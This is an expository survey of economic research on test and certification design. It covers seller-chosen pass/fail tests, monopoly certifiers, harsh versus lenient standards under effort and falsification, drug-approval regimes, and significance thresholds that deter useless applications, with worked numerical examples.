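A seller tests if the cost is below some cutoff. The average price over all sellers is v, and those who don't test get the nondisclosure price π*, so those who do must earn more than π* by

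(v − π*) / (share of sellers who test)

In equilibrium, the expected gain from testing equals the cost for the seller who is just willing to test. DeMarzo and colleagues work through an example in which the asset is worth 0 or 1, the test never gives a null result, and testing costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. In equilibrium, the 47.4% of sellers whose cost is at most 0.128 take the test. They receive 0.567 on average before costs, compared with a nondisclosure price of 0.439.

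Sellers with costs below about 6.7% are better off than they would be without testing. Their gain comes from sellers with higher costs, and the tests use up about 2.7% of a good asset's value per seller in the market.

Raising the minimum standard slightly helps because prices become more informative and fewer sellers spend money on tests. Less testing means some information is lost, but each pass reveals more, and this gain is much larger than the loss. This is because sellers start at the pass mark where the nondisclosure price is lowest. Near that minimum, a small rise in the mark hardly changes the nondisclosure price, so it hardly changes the reward for testing.

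This argument applies only to small increases. In the following table, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, costs are exponentially distributed with an average of 0.25, and the test itself never produces a null result.

| Minimum pass mark | Sellers who test | Spent on tests, per seller | Variance of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sellers choose 0.415) | 49.5% | 0.038 | 0.0176 |
| 0.5 | 48.3% | 0.035 | 0.0199 |
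| 0.6 | 44.2% | 0.029 | 0.0193 |
| 0.7 | 37.7% | 0.021 | 0.0156 |

A minimum of 0.5 improves information by 13% and reduces the number of tests by only about one in 40. At 0.7, so many sellers give up that prices are less informative than with no standard, although less money is spent on tests. A tax on testing would also cut spending, but sellers would still choose a pass mark that was too low.

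### When a certifier sells the test

In many markets an outside body designs the test and charges for it, as with credit ratings or organic labels. DeMarzo and colleagues assume that a single certifier announces a test and a fee, and that buyers can see both. For any given number of sellers who buy certificates, the certifier wants the nondisclosure price to be as low as possible, because sellers can stay silent instead of buying a certificate. The certifier therefore follows the minimum principle too.

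But the certifier also charges a fee, which drives some sellers away. With the same costs as before, it charges 4.2% of a good asset's value and tests 30% of sellers instead of 47.4%. Since fewer sellers test, buyers are less suspicious of a seller who discloses nothing, and they pay more for the asset. The pass mark equals this nondisclosure price, so it rises from 43.9% to 46.6%.

A monopoly certifier's higher mark has a different effect from the planner's. With the costs used in the table, the certifier would raise the mark from 0.415 to 0.461, but only 27% of sellers would test and the variance of prices would halve to 0.0090. A planner who imposed a still higher mark would also need to control the fee, because otherwise the certifier would raise it and even fewer sellers would test.

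Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 paper, *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier that commits to a test and a fee, faces no testing costs, and never gets a null result. This certifier charges for a test that reveals essentially nothing. DeMarzo and colleagues explain this as a special case of the minimum principle. Without null results, buyers can assume that a silent seller has the worst possible quality. In the uniform example, buyers would pay a silent seller 0, so every seller will pay nearly 0.5 for a certificate that shows only that quality isn't the very worst, and the certifier takes almost the whole value of the market. When some sellers are silent because of a null result, the nondisclosure price can't fall so far, and passing the test has to tell buyers more about quality.

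Lizzeri's outcome also depends on buyers expecting everyone to hold a certificate. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) studies which tests and fees ensure that sellers always take the test when they can hide their scores. If buyers expect nobody to test, they pay the average value for an asset without a score, so a seller will pay only for a test that might prove the asset better than average. Lizzeri's empty certificate cannot do that. In the uniform example, a certifier could charge just under 0.125 for a pass/fail test with a pass mark of 0.5 and be sure that sellers would take it. This certifier earns a quarter of what Lizzeri's does and has to provide real information.

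DeMarzo and colleagues left open what happens when a seller can take several tests and show only some of the results. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) studies a version of this question. An intermediary sells separate signals about an asset, and the asset's seller decides which to buy and then which to disclose. The intermediary tries to maximize its revenue in the equilibrium that is worst for it.

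### Sellers who already know something

DeMarzo and colleagues also sketch a case where the seller has private good or bad news before choosing a test. They look for equilibria in which the choice of test reveals the news.

Sellers with bad news follow the minimum principle and set their pass mark at the nondisclosure price. Sellers with good news choose a harder test, just hard enough to deter those with bad news from copying them. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely. After good news, the chance of each quality level rises steadily with quality, starting from zero, and after bad news it falls steadily to zero, so the overall spread is still even. If half of all tests give a null result, sellers with bad news choose a mark of 0.420 and sellers with good news choose 0.594.

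The harder test is a costly signal. Among sellers with good news whose test produces a result, 65% pass at the harder mark of 0.594, compared with 82% at the easier one. They accept the extra failures because buyers pay more for a pass that a badly informed imitator would be unlikely to get. The sellers choose the strict standard themselves, so no planner has to impose it.

DeMarzo and colleagues show that sellers who dislike risk choose easier tests than in the basic model, while sellers who gain disproportionately from high prices choose harder ones. A seller who can keep and use the asset belongs to the second group if keeping it is worth more than the nondisclosure price. In the uniform example, a seller for whom keeping the asset is worth 0.45 would raise the pass mark from 0.414 to 0.45.

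### When pass/fail is strictly better for the sender

In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, sellers choose pass/fail tests only because more detailed tests bring them no extra benefit. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, found a reason for senders to prefer pass/fail tests even if every test is free and equally reliable. In his model, the sender wants the receiver to accept, but only the receiver knows the value of their alternative. The receiver accepts if expected quality is higher than that value, and middling values are the most common.

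Before testing, this sender would like to reveal exact results at the low end, because a moderately poor result still persuades some receivers. After getting such a result, the sender would rather hide it. Shishkin (2019), in an earlier version, explains how a pass/fail test eases this conflict. A fairly low pass mark groups mediocre results with excellent ones, which makes the sender willing to disclose them, so choosing such a test works as a commitment to disclose more often.

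This matters most when null results are common, because senders can then easily excuse silence and are strongly tempted to hide results. When null results are rare, the sender chooses a test that reports "pass" for very good results, "fail" for very bad ones, and the exact quality for those in between.

As pass/fail tests become more reliable, the pass mark rises if the receiver can see which test a silent sender took and falls if it can't. The table for the uniform example covers the hidden case, where the mark falls from 0.414 to 0.091. Shishkin also found that senders set a higher pass mark when their choice is hidden, and that the gap shrinks as reliability improves.

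Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) studied senders who pay both to gather evidence and to certify it. They found that the receiver always prefers the gathering to be hidden, and prefers certification to cost the sender something.

### Receivers with a test of their own

The receiver may also be able to run a test. For example, a regulator can sample the air near a factory as well as read the owner's report. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) let the receiver commit to a test with a limited number of grades before the sender decides what to disclose.

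A receiver that commits to a test before the sender's decision does better with a random pass mark, even though a fixed mark gives the most information and the receiver would use one if it chose the test afterwards. Suppose a factory whose owner stays silent gets a rating of 0.7 if it passes the regulator's test and 0.3 if it fails. An owner who can prove a quality of 0.6 and is sure to pass will stay silent and get 0.7. If the mark is uncertain and the factory has an even chance of failing, its expected rating under silence is only 0.5, so the owner discloses. The best test makes the result uncertain only for factories of intermediate quality. Lichtig and Mass compare it to US bank stress tests, whose models the Federal Reserve keeps confidential.

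In their main model, the receiver commits to the test but then responds to the evidence as it sees fit. They also find that a receiver that can commit to its response does better still, by rewarding disclosure and penalising silence more than the evidence warrants. Hart, Kremer and Perry found that committing to a response adds nothing, but that result applies to receivers that have no information of their own.

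### Testing what people do or what they achieve

A planner who sets a minimum standard must also decide whether to test outputs, as ENERGY STAR does when it certifies appliances by measured energy use, or inputs, as ISO 9001 does when it certifies a firm's quality management procedures. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, ask which kind of test leads to the highest total output when producers differ in talent and buyers pay according to the output they expect.

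A test of output alone is never the best choice, even though buyers care only about output. Talented producers, whose effort is the most productive, can pass it with little effort. A test of inputs requires the same effort from everyone, but passing it guarantees nothing about output. If buyers believe that only untalented producers would pass, they pay little for the certificate, and nobody finds it worth earning.

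To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose that output is talent times effort, talent is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the cost of effort is effort squared.

| Test | Requirement | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Best output test | Output of 1.78 | 1.19 |
| Input test, if buyers are optimistic | Effort of 1.5 | 2.25 |
| The same test, if buyers are pessimistic | Effort of 1.5 | 0 |
| Safest input test | Effort of 1 | 1.50 |
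| Combined test | Output of 2.40, or output of 1.44 with effort of 1.44 | 2.08 |

Camboni and Carnehl prove that a certifier who fears pessimistic buyers should use a combined pass/fail test, which a producer passes by reaching a high output bar, or a lower one with sufficient effort. The lower bar sets the least that buyers will pay for a certificate. The high bar must be low enough that the most talented producer would aim for it even if buyers paid only that minimum. In the example, the most talented producer can reach an output of 2.40 at a cost of 1.44, which is exactly the minimum output that a pass guarantees. Once buyers expect talented producers to pass, they pay more for the certificate, which makes it worth earning for the others too.

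## 2019 to 2022: harsh or lenient standards when senders respond with effort

When sellers choose their own test, a planner can improve information by raising the pass mark. The right direction is less clear when senders can put effort into their evidence. For example, a student can study for an exam or learn to game it, and a drug company can extend a trial or abandon it. A receiver can influence this effort by committing to a pass mark above or below the ex post cutoff, and economists have found reasons for both.

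In *A Theory of Conservatism*, Li (2001) studied a group that makes a decision using evidence its members gather. Each member bears the full burden of their own effort but shares the benefit of a better decision with everyone else, so they all put in too little effort. Li's remedy is for the group to commit to requiring stronger evidence for the option it initially favours. A panel that expects to hire a candidate would turn the candidate down unless the evidence was clearly favourable, even though mildly favourable evidence would normally be enough.

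The panel makes some decisions that look wrong on the evidence, but it has more evidence. If it were going to hire the candidate almost regardless, an extra hour of checking references would hardly matter. Under the stricter rule, the decision depends on what the members find, so they look harder. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, describe excessive caution, voting and delay as partial remedies for incentive problems of this kind.

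### Candidates who can raise their scores

The candidate does nothing in Li's model. In the model of Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, candidates know whether they are fit for the job, and put hidden effort into their scores after a manager has committed to a pass mark s. The manager considers hiring an unfit candidate as bad as rejecting a fit one. If there are κ unfit candidates for every fit one, the manager's expected loss per fit candidate is

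loss = (chance that a fit candidate fails) + κ × (chance that an unfit candidate passes)

Both chances depend on s directly and also through its effect on how much effort each type makes. The ex post cutoff leaves out the effect through effort.

In a simple interpretation of one of their examples, scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, and a candidate who is lucky or well prepared gets a second attempt and keeps the better score. Fit candidates always get a second attempt. Unfit candidates choose their probability e of getting one, and the effort this takes lowers their payoff by e²/2, where being hired is worth 1.

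A second attempt helps only a candidate who would fail the first time and pass the second, which happens with probability s(1 − s). An unfit candidate's optimal effort is therefore also s(1 − s), which peaks at a pass mark of 0.5. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun prove that each type's effort rises and then falls as the pass mark increases, provided that more preparation raises scores in line with the monotone likelihood ratio property and the cost of effort rises fast enough.

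The first two rows of the table use this example. In the last two rows, only fit candidates make an effort. They start with an even chance of a second attempt and can increase it at the same cost, while unfit candidates get only one attempt. The ex post cutoff is the mark that would be best given the effort candidates make at the committed mark.

| Who makes the effort | Unfit to fit candidates | Ex post cutoff | Committed mark | Standard |
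|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit | 5 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.74 | Harsh |
| Unfit | 4 to 5 | 0.38 | 0.34 | Lenient |
| Fit | 5 to 4 | 0.67 | 0.63 | Lenient |
| Fit | 4 to 5 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Harsh |

Effort is greatest when the mark is 0.5, so a manager who wants to discourage faking moves the mark away from 0.5. If most candidates are unfit, the mark is already above 0.5, and the manager raises it. If most are fit, the mark is already below 0.5, and the manager lowers it, because an unfit candidate who will probably pass anyway has little reason to cheat. A manager who wants fit candidates to prepare moves the mark towards 0.5.

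Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun prove that the same pattern holds whenever one type's effort matters much more than the other's. The committed rule usually reinforces the manager's first opinion of the candidates when faking matters most but, like Li's rule, usually counteracts that opinion when honest preparation matters most.

The gains in the example are small. Suppose the manager gains 1 from each fit hire and loses 1 from each unfit one. In the first row, a manager who can't commit ends up with a mark of 0.67 and a payoff of 0.078 per fit candidate. The harsh mark raises the payoff to 0.081. Moving the mark equally far in the wrong direction would lower the payoff to 0.069, so a manager who misjudges which type is making the effort loses more than twice what the right adjustment gains.

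It can also be hard to work out whether the best standard is harsh or lenient. When both fit and unfit candidates respond strongly, the best standard in one example switches from harsh to lenient, back to harsh and then to lenient again as the share of unfit candidates rises. It can also jump, so that two nearly identical groups of candidates face very different tests. If fit candidates get a second attempt only a third of the time, the best standard is about 0.21 when unfit candidates are just in the minority and 0.79 when they are just in the majority.

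A lenient standard makes the manager and both types of candidate better off than they would be without commitment, while a harsh standard helps the manager but makes the candidates worse off.

Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun point to drugs that American regulators had identified as potential breakthroughs based on early evidence. Regulators approved some of these drugs even though later trials found little benefit. A lenient standard for promising drugs would lead to such approvals, but so would pressure from patients with no other treatment. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun leave the empirical test to others.

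### Testing only those who claim to be fit

The manager can do better by first asking candidates whether they are fit. Those who claim to be fit take the test. The manager doesn't test those who admit to being unfit, but hires some of them at random, just often enough to make honesty as attractive as faking.

In the first row, the best mark under this scheme is 0.67. An unfit candidate who took the test at that mark with the optimal amount of effort would pass 37.6% of the time. Given the effort involved, this is worth as much to the candidate as a 35.2% chance of a job without effort, so the manager hires 35.2% of those who admit to being unfit. Nobody fakes, slightly fewer unfit people get jobs than under an ordinary test with the same mark, and the manager's payoff rises to 0.108, compared with 0.081 from committing to a harsh mark alone.

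Candidates of both types also prefer this scheme to the harsh mark of 0.74. When most candidates are fit, they prefer a plain lenient standard, because its mark is lower than the one the manager would use after asking.

The scheme demands a great deal of commitment. The manager must hire people who have just admitted that they are unfit, and must reject the 45% of test-takers who fail, even though everyone who takes the test is fit. Few employers could keep either promise, so the scheme is more useful as a measure of how much faking costs than as a hiring policy.

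### Why some models always favour a harsh standard

Faking can also lead to a harsh standard. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda (2019) studied senders who pay to distort their evidence and whose quality is spread evenly over a range. According to Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, the distortion in that model always hurts the receiver, and a receiver that can commit always chooses a harsh standard. The model that can favor a lenient standard also allows low-quality senders to fake, so the different conclusions must come from other assumptions. The most visible difference is that it has two types of sender, while the 2019 model has a continuous range.

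Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) also found a reason to set a high pass mark when senders can falsify what goes into a test. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarises their result as showing that the best test has a pass mark above the quality the receiver requires, so that even qualified senders have to falsify to pass.

To see why this can make sense, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the receiver wants to accept senders with a quality of at least 0.5. The test measures quality exactly unless the sender inflates the result. Inflating it by 0.2 takes as much effort as acceptance is worth, and smaller amounts take proportionally less.

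With a pass mark of 0.5, senders with quality between 0.3 and 0.5 inflate their results and pass. With a pass mark of 0.7, only senders with quality of at least 0.5 find it worthwhile to reach it, so the receiver makes no mistakes. A fifth of all senders falsify in both cases, at the same total cost, but at the higher mark all those who falsify are qualified. The receiver has to be willing to reject an honest result of 0.65, because otherwise senders with quality just below 0.5 would inflate their results to that level.

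A strict standard works only if a bigger lie takes more effort. *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2020) considers a sender who wants to persuade a receiver with a surprising result and can either run experiments to find one or fabricate it. A higher threshold makes it harder to find a real result that qualifies, so it may encourage manipulation. If a strong result is as easy to fabricate as a weak one, a strict standard makes persuasion harder only for honest senders.

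The cost of lying may also differ between senders. In *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), it depends on the sender's true score and on other traits, such as skill at gaming the test or discomfort with lying. The designer may also count the resources senders waste on falsification as a loss. Such a designer might reasonably object to the example with the 0.7 mark, where all the waste falls on qualified senders.

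### A company that pays for research over time

Senders can also respond to a standard by changing how much honest research they do. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that tests a product in public and can stop at any time. Nobody knows at the start whether the product is good. The company pays for the research and wants approval either way, while an evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Delay makes both worse off.

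As results come in, the company and the evaluator revise a shared belief that the product is good. The company abandons the project if the belief falls too low, and the evaluator approves if it rises high enough. Henry and Ottaviani compare three regimes, which they match to stages in the history of American drug law:

- Under *company authority*, the company can ask for approval only once, and the evaluator must then say yes or no.
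- With *no commitment*, the evaluator can keep refusing until it sees more research.
- With *evaluator commitment*, the evaluator announces at the start the belief at which it will approve.

Suppose, for example, that a drug has a 40% chance of being good, and that the evaluator's gain from a good drug equals its loss from a bad one. If the evaluator had to decide immediately, it would approve a drug only if it believed the drug was at least 50% likely to be good. One period is the time in which research on a good drug typically multiplies the odds that it is good by about 2.7. A period of research costs the company 22% of what approval is worth to it, and both sides discount the future at a rate of 11% per period. Solving the model gives the following results, with the evaluator's payoff shown as a fraction of its gain from a good drug and the company's as a fraction of the value of approval.

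| Regime | Company gives up at | Evaluator approves at | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved | Evaluator's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company authority | 9% | 50% | 95% | 63% | 0 | 0.66 |
| No commitment | 26% | 90% | 49% | 4% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Evaluator commitment | 18% | 79% | 71% | 13% | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Under company authority, the company stops and asks for approval as soon as the belief reaches 50%. The evaluator is then indifferent between approving and rejecting, so it gains nothing on average from the process.

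An evaluator that can ask for more research will do so, because the company pays for it. It approves the drug only once it is 90% sure the drug is good, the point at which the loss from further delay outweighs the value of being surer. The company expects a long, expensive trial, so it gives up once the probability that the drug is good falls to 26%. As a result, more than half of the good drugs never reach the market.

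Commitment lowers the approval standard from 90% to 79%. The 90% standard is best for the evaluator if the company's quitting point is fixed, so lowering it slightly does the evaluator almost no harm. But the lower standard also makes the company persist for longer after bad results, which benefits the evaluator because some good drugs have discouraging early results. The evaluator keeps lowering the standard until the harm from additional bad approvals cancels out this benefit.

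Henry and Ottaviani prove that commitment always lowers the standard in this way when the evaluator finds it worthwhile to have some research done. The company also benefits because it faces an easier test. The standard is lenient only compared with the 90% the evaluator would otherwise require, and it is still well above the 50% at which the evaluator would approve if no more research were possible.

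The evaluator requires a higher final belief for drugs that look better at the outset, because the company needs less encouragement to test them. A drug that started at 50% would need to reach about 82%. It would still need less evidence than the drug that started at 40%, since the research would have to raise its odds by a factor of about 4.7, compared with 5.6.

Company authority can still be best for society, because the evaluator's payoff excludes the company's profits and the evaluator ignores them when setting its standard. In the example, company authority gives the larger combined payoff unless the evaluator's stake in a good drug is more than about 2.7 times the company's. Henry and Ottaviani prove that it always gives a larger combined payoff than evaluator commitment when research is expensive enough. This comparison counts a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar of patient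 benefit, which a regulator charged only with protecting patients would reject.

### When a planner would be stricter

An evaluator that pays nothing for research never wants less of it, but a planner who takes the cost into account may. Henry and Ottaviani consider a planner who takes over the approval decision, and they assume that the company earns a fixed price from buyers if it wins approval.

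If the price is low, the company does too little research, so the planner commits to a lower standard than it would apply without commitment. If the price is high, the company keeps testing drugs with poor prospects because even a small chance of approval is worth so much. The planner then commits to a stricter standard to make the company give up sooner. When a drug looks poor enough at the start, the planner sets a standard so high that no trial takes place.

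Regulators can block a trial more directly. Henry and Ottaviani note that in 2013 American regulators received 1,410 applications to begin testing and put 8.9% on hold, though they later allowed about half of those. They also mention that about 1,000 trials of cancer immunotherapy were competing for a limited number of patients in 2017. If each trial makes it harder for others to recruit, it imposes a burden that the company running it doesn't bear, which strengthens the case for a strict standard.

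### Relaxing the standard after bad news

In the commitment regime of Henry and Ottaviani, the approval standard stays the same throughout the trial. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) shows that the evaluator can do better by lowering the standard after bad results.

In the example, the company gives up when the belief falls to 18%, and the evaluator then gets nothing. Suppose that, when the company is about to give up, the evaluator lowers the approval standard from 79% to 60%. The company now continues until the belief falls to 11%, and the evaluator still benefits from any approval at 60%. Lowering the standard at this point raises the evaluator's expected payoff from 0.187 to 0.202.

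The best rule lowers the standard in many small steps instead of one large one. The standard stays fixed until the company is about to quit, and then falls just enough to keep it going. If results improve, the standard stays where it is. It falls again only if the evidence reaches a new low, and once the evidence falls below some point, the evaluator lets the project end. Unlike the best fixed standard, the initial standard under this rule doesn't depend on how promising the drug looked at the start.

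A regulator could approximate this by letting a company whose trial has failed run another with the same requirements. The second trial starts with weaker overall evidence, so succeeding in it leaves the total below what a success in the first trial would have reached. McClellan's rule therefore implies that mistaken approvals should be more common among drugs that took a long time to win approval. A fixed standard would produce the same error rate however long the trial lasted.

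McClellan's rule may be easier to keep than it looks. When the company initially knows no more than the regulator, he finds an equilibrium without commitment that leads to the same outcome. In Henry and Ottaviani's no-commitment regime, which has a much higher standard, strategies can depend only on the current belief, so the regulator's past promises have no influence.

If the company has private information, an optimistic company should face a lower standard, but then every company would claim to be optimistic. McClellan's solution is a fast track with a low initial standard. If the results fall to a set level, the company leaves the fast track and the standard jumps up, then gradually comes down. A company that secretly has a poor drug expects to trigger the jump more often, so the threat deters it more than it deters an honest applicant. The regulator can offer this menu of choices only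 if it can commit to it.

Private information also changes how research costs affect the regulator. If the company has no private information, higher costs always hurt the regulator because the company gives up sooner. If the company knows something about its drug, higher costs can help because they make a long trial less attractive to a company with a poor drug. McClellan sees this as a reason to make companies pay for their own trials.

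A receiver that worries about faking may want to keep its test constant. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer that has a worker on probation and chooses at each moment how to test them. A bad worker can make an effort to imitate a good one, which limits how intensively the employer can test without provoking manipulation. An employer that can't commit mostly uses one-sided tests, which can produce either a pass that leads to hiring or a failure that leads to firing, but not both. An employer that can commit keeps the same test throughout probation, even when it is almost certain whether the worker is good. McClellan's regulator, by contrast, always sees genuine results. It adjusts its standard to keep the company's research going and, when the company has private information, to discourage false claims of optimism.

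### When effort makes the sender better

So far, effort has changed only the evidence, but it may also change the sender's quality, as when a student learns the subject while preparing for the exam. Taylor and Yildirim (2011) studied a receiver who can see how able a sender is but not whether the sender's work turned out well. According to Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, the best standard is harsh for senders who find effort easy and lenient for those who find it hard. A harsh standard motivates an able sender, but a less able one might give up.

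Ghislandi and Kuhn (2016), in *Asymmetric information in the regulation of the access to markets*, ask whether to require a trial at all. In their model, a company makes a hidden effort to develop a good drug, and if it fails, it can pay to manipulate the trial. Requiring a trial adds to the company's costs, but without one, buyers who can't tell good drugs from bad will pay less for a good one. A trial that is easy to manipulate still adds to costs but does little to raise the price of a good drug. In their simulations, requiring a trial leads companies to put more effort into innovation if the trial is good enough at identifying poor drugs.

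The models differ on whether the committed standard is higher or lower, largely because they make different assumptions about who responds and how. In the table, "higher" and "lower" are relative to the standard the same receiver would apply without commitment, unless stated otherwise.

| Model | How people respond to the standard | Direction of the committed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Committee members gather too little evidence | Against the option favoured at the outset |
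| Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, mainly faking | Unfit candidates raise their scores | Harsh if most are unfit, lenient if most are fit |
| Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, mainly honest effort | Fit candidates raise their scores | Lenient if most are unfit, harsh if most are fit |
| Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda | Senders distort evidence; quality is spread evenly | Always harsh |
| Perez-Richet and Skreta | Senders falsify what goes into the test | Pass mark above the quality required |
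| Henry and Ottaviani, evaluator | Company stops research too early | Lower |
| Henry and Ottaviani, planner facing a high price | Company continues research too long | Higher |
| McClellan, no private information | Company may quit after bad results | Fixed at first, then falling after bad results |
| Taylor and Yildirim | Effort improves the sender's quality | Harsh if effort is cheap, lenient if it is costly |

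## 2016 to 2026: acceptance thresholds that make bad applications unprofitable

The receiver in an effort model has to know how common bad senders are and how strongly each type will respond in order to choose between a harsh and a lenient standard. Regulators seldom know either. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) proposed a rule that needs only two numbers, the cost of a trial and the sender's profit from approval.

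Let C be the cost of a trial, R the value of approval and α the false-pass rate, the chance that a useless product passes. (Statisticians call α the significance level of the test.) By the same reasoning as in the two-type example, a company that knows its drug is useless has no reason to run a trial if

α ≤ C/R

At the customary 5% significance level, a useless product is worth testing once the prize exceeds 20 times the cost. If the regulator requires two independent trials with a false-pass rate of 2.5% each, a useless product passes both 0.0625% of the time, and testing it pays only if the prize exceeds 1,600 times the combined cost. Tetenov put the cost of an average Phase III trial, the large final trial before a company seeks approval, at around 15% of the prize. For such a drug, a 5% test is stricter than it needs to be to deter companies from testing useless products.

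The rule also helps to explain why researchers usually fix the false-pass rate and accept whatever share of good products the test then misses. Under most theories of statistical decision, as Tetenov noted, the receiver should balance the two errors instead. A fixed limit on false passes makes more sense if exceeding it would attract many bad senders.

### A guarantee that holds for any mix of senders

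A *maximin* rule has a worst possible outcome at least as good as that of any other rule. Here the receiver doesn't know π, the share of potential senders who are bad, and judges each rule by its outcome under the least favorable value of π.

Let β be the chance that a good sender passes. The receiver gains G by accepting a good sender and loses L by accepting a bad one. If good senders apply, its average payoff per potential sender is

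(1 − π)βG if α ≤ C/R

(1 − π)βG − παL if α > C/R

The first expression is never negative, while the second always becomes negative as π approaches 1. No rule can guarantee more than zero, because if every sender is bad, the best the receiver can do is accept nobody. The maximin rules are therefore exactly those with α at or below C/R, and a receiver who uses one never does worse than if they rejected everyone.

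Bates and colleagues prove this for any number of types. The receiver needs to know only that good products help and bad ones hurt, not the values of G and L.

The guarantee protects the receiver against losing on average. Suppose a test passes 80% of good products and 5% of useless ones, and the receiver gains as much from accepting a good product as it loses from accepting a useless one. If the prize is more than 20 times the cost of applying, even senders with useless products profit on average from applying, and the receiver loses on average once more than 94% of potential senders are bad.

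The guarantee is also rather weak, since rejecting everybody satisfies it. Among the pass marks that deter bad senders, the receiver should pick the most lenient, where α equals C/R, because it approves the most good products.

### What the guarantee needs

In a 2012 talk, Tetenov named three features of the setting: proponents gain from approval even if their innovation does harm, they know something about its quality, and they pay for the data in advance. For the simple rule to work, the sender must also know whether its product is bad, the receiver must know the cost and the prize, and the evidence must be impossible to fake. If a company could fabricate a pass for the price of a trial, α would be irrelevant. The receiver must also stick to the pass mark even when it knows that only good senders have applied, as in the two-type example.

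Tetenov's formula assumes that senders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. Bates and colleagues show that risk-averse companies with useless products also stay out, since a gamble that doesn't pay on average is even less attractive to them. Only a company that enjoys risk would apply with a useless product. But risk aversion can also keep some good senders away.

The threshold still works if a company repeats a failed trial, as long as it pays the full cost each time, because every new attempt also loses money on average. But the threshold has to be stricter when one payment buys several chances at approval. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval for each use of a drug is worth $100 million. For a single use, a 10% false-pass rate is low enough. If the same trial tests ten uses at no extra cost, a useless drug would win one approval on average, worth $100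 million, so the rate for each use has to fall to 1%. If every additional use costs another $10 million to test, 10% is still low enough. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude more generally that the receiver should correct for the number of hypotheses only to the extent that research costs don't rise with it.

### Would a drug company test a placebo?

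Bates and colleagues calculated what a company would expect to earn by putting a placebo through three simplified versions of American drug approval. The *standard* version requires two successful trials. The *modernised* version requires one trial with a stronger result. The *accelerated* version requires success in at least one of two trials. This is looser than the FDA's usual practice, although the FDA did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one positive trial and one negative one.

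They assumed that the final trials cost $50 million in total. Published estimates are much higher, up to almost $300 million, but a bluffing company would choose small, cheap trials. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Version | Placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | Bluffing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million | $80 billion |
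| Modernised | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million | $10 billion |
| Accelerated | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion | $1 billion |

The two-trial rule deters bluffing for nearly every drug, but the accelerated rule barely deters it for an ordinary drug. Bates and colleagues use this to criticise proposals for much looser significance levels, including one analysis that recommended levels from 1% to 30% depending on the disease. That analysis weighed approving ineffective drugs against rejecting effective ones for a fixed set of drugs, and left out the additional trials a looser level would attract.

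The right-hand side of the table probably exaggerates the danger, because the danger depends on how much a useless drug would earn, and doctors and insurers would notice that it didn't work before it earned $100 billion. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) reached a more relaxed conclusion. In its model, companies know how effective their product is and choose how many patients to enrol, paying for each one. The paper defines the critical level as the false-pass rate at which a company would break even if its product were exactly as good as existing treatments.

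Such a product passes with probability α however many patients the company enrols, so the company would run the smallest trial allowed. The critical level is therefore the cost of that trial divided by R, the same ratio as Tetenov's. No bad product enters at any level below it, so making the test even stricter only keeps out more good ones. Hossain and colleagues prove that the best level is never stricter than the critical one, whatever the mix of products and however much the receiver dislikes false approvals.

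Hossain and colleagues then used public figures to estimate the critical level for three groups of drugs. Median fixed costs were $648 million for cancer drugs, $141 million for cardiovascular drugs and $886 million for vaccines. Ignoring the cost per patient, the critical level is 5% at revenues of about $13 billion, $2.8 billion and $17.7 billion, respectively. They found that these revenues were roughly in the middle of the range for each group, and concluded that 5% suits a typical drug. For a cancer drug earning $5 billion, the critical level was between 10% and 20%.

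The two calculations differ mostly in what they count as the cost of applying. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* includes research and development in its fixed costs, which is right for a company deciding whether to start work on a drug. A company that already has a failed candidate has spent that money, so it compares the value of approval only with the cost of the trial. If the trial costs $50 million, a single 5% test stops deterring the company once approval is worth $1 billion. Since drug companies have many abandoned candidates, the lower cost figure seems better for judging whether a rule keeps out bluffers. The revenue figures are also rough, and the calculation uses one 5% test, although the agency normally expects two.

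### Letting the reward grow with the evidence

A single false-pass rate can't suit every product, because C/R varies by product and the company usually knows its market better than the regulator does. Bates and colleagues address this by replacing the pass mark with a licence whose value depends on the strength of the evidence.

They measure the evidence with an *e-value*, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the product is useless. Ramdas and Wang write in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025) that the name is about five years old, although statisticians have used the idea in some form for most of a century.

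Likelihood ratios are the main example. Take the test that passes 80% of good products and 5% of useless ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and a failure has one of 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. For a useless product the average is

0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1

The ratio always averages 1 over useless products, because taking the average multiplies each ratio by its own denominator. The denominators cancel, leaving the probabilities for good products, which add up to 1.

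If the regulator lets the company earn at most C times the e-value, a company that spends $10 million on a trial could earn up to $160 million if the drug passes and up to $2.1 million if it fails. A company with a useless drug would get back its $10 million on average, so it would gain nothing by applying. A company with a good drug could earn up to $128 million on average. In effect, the company bets the cost of the trial that its drug works, at odds that would be fair if the drug were useless.

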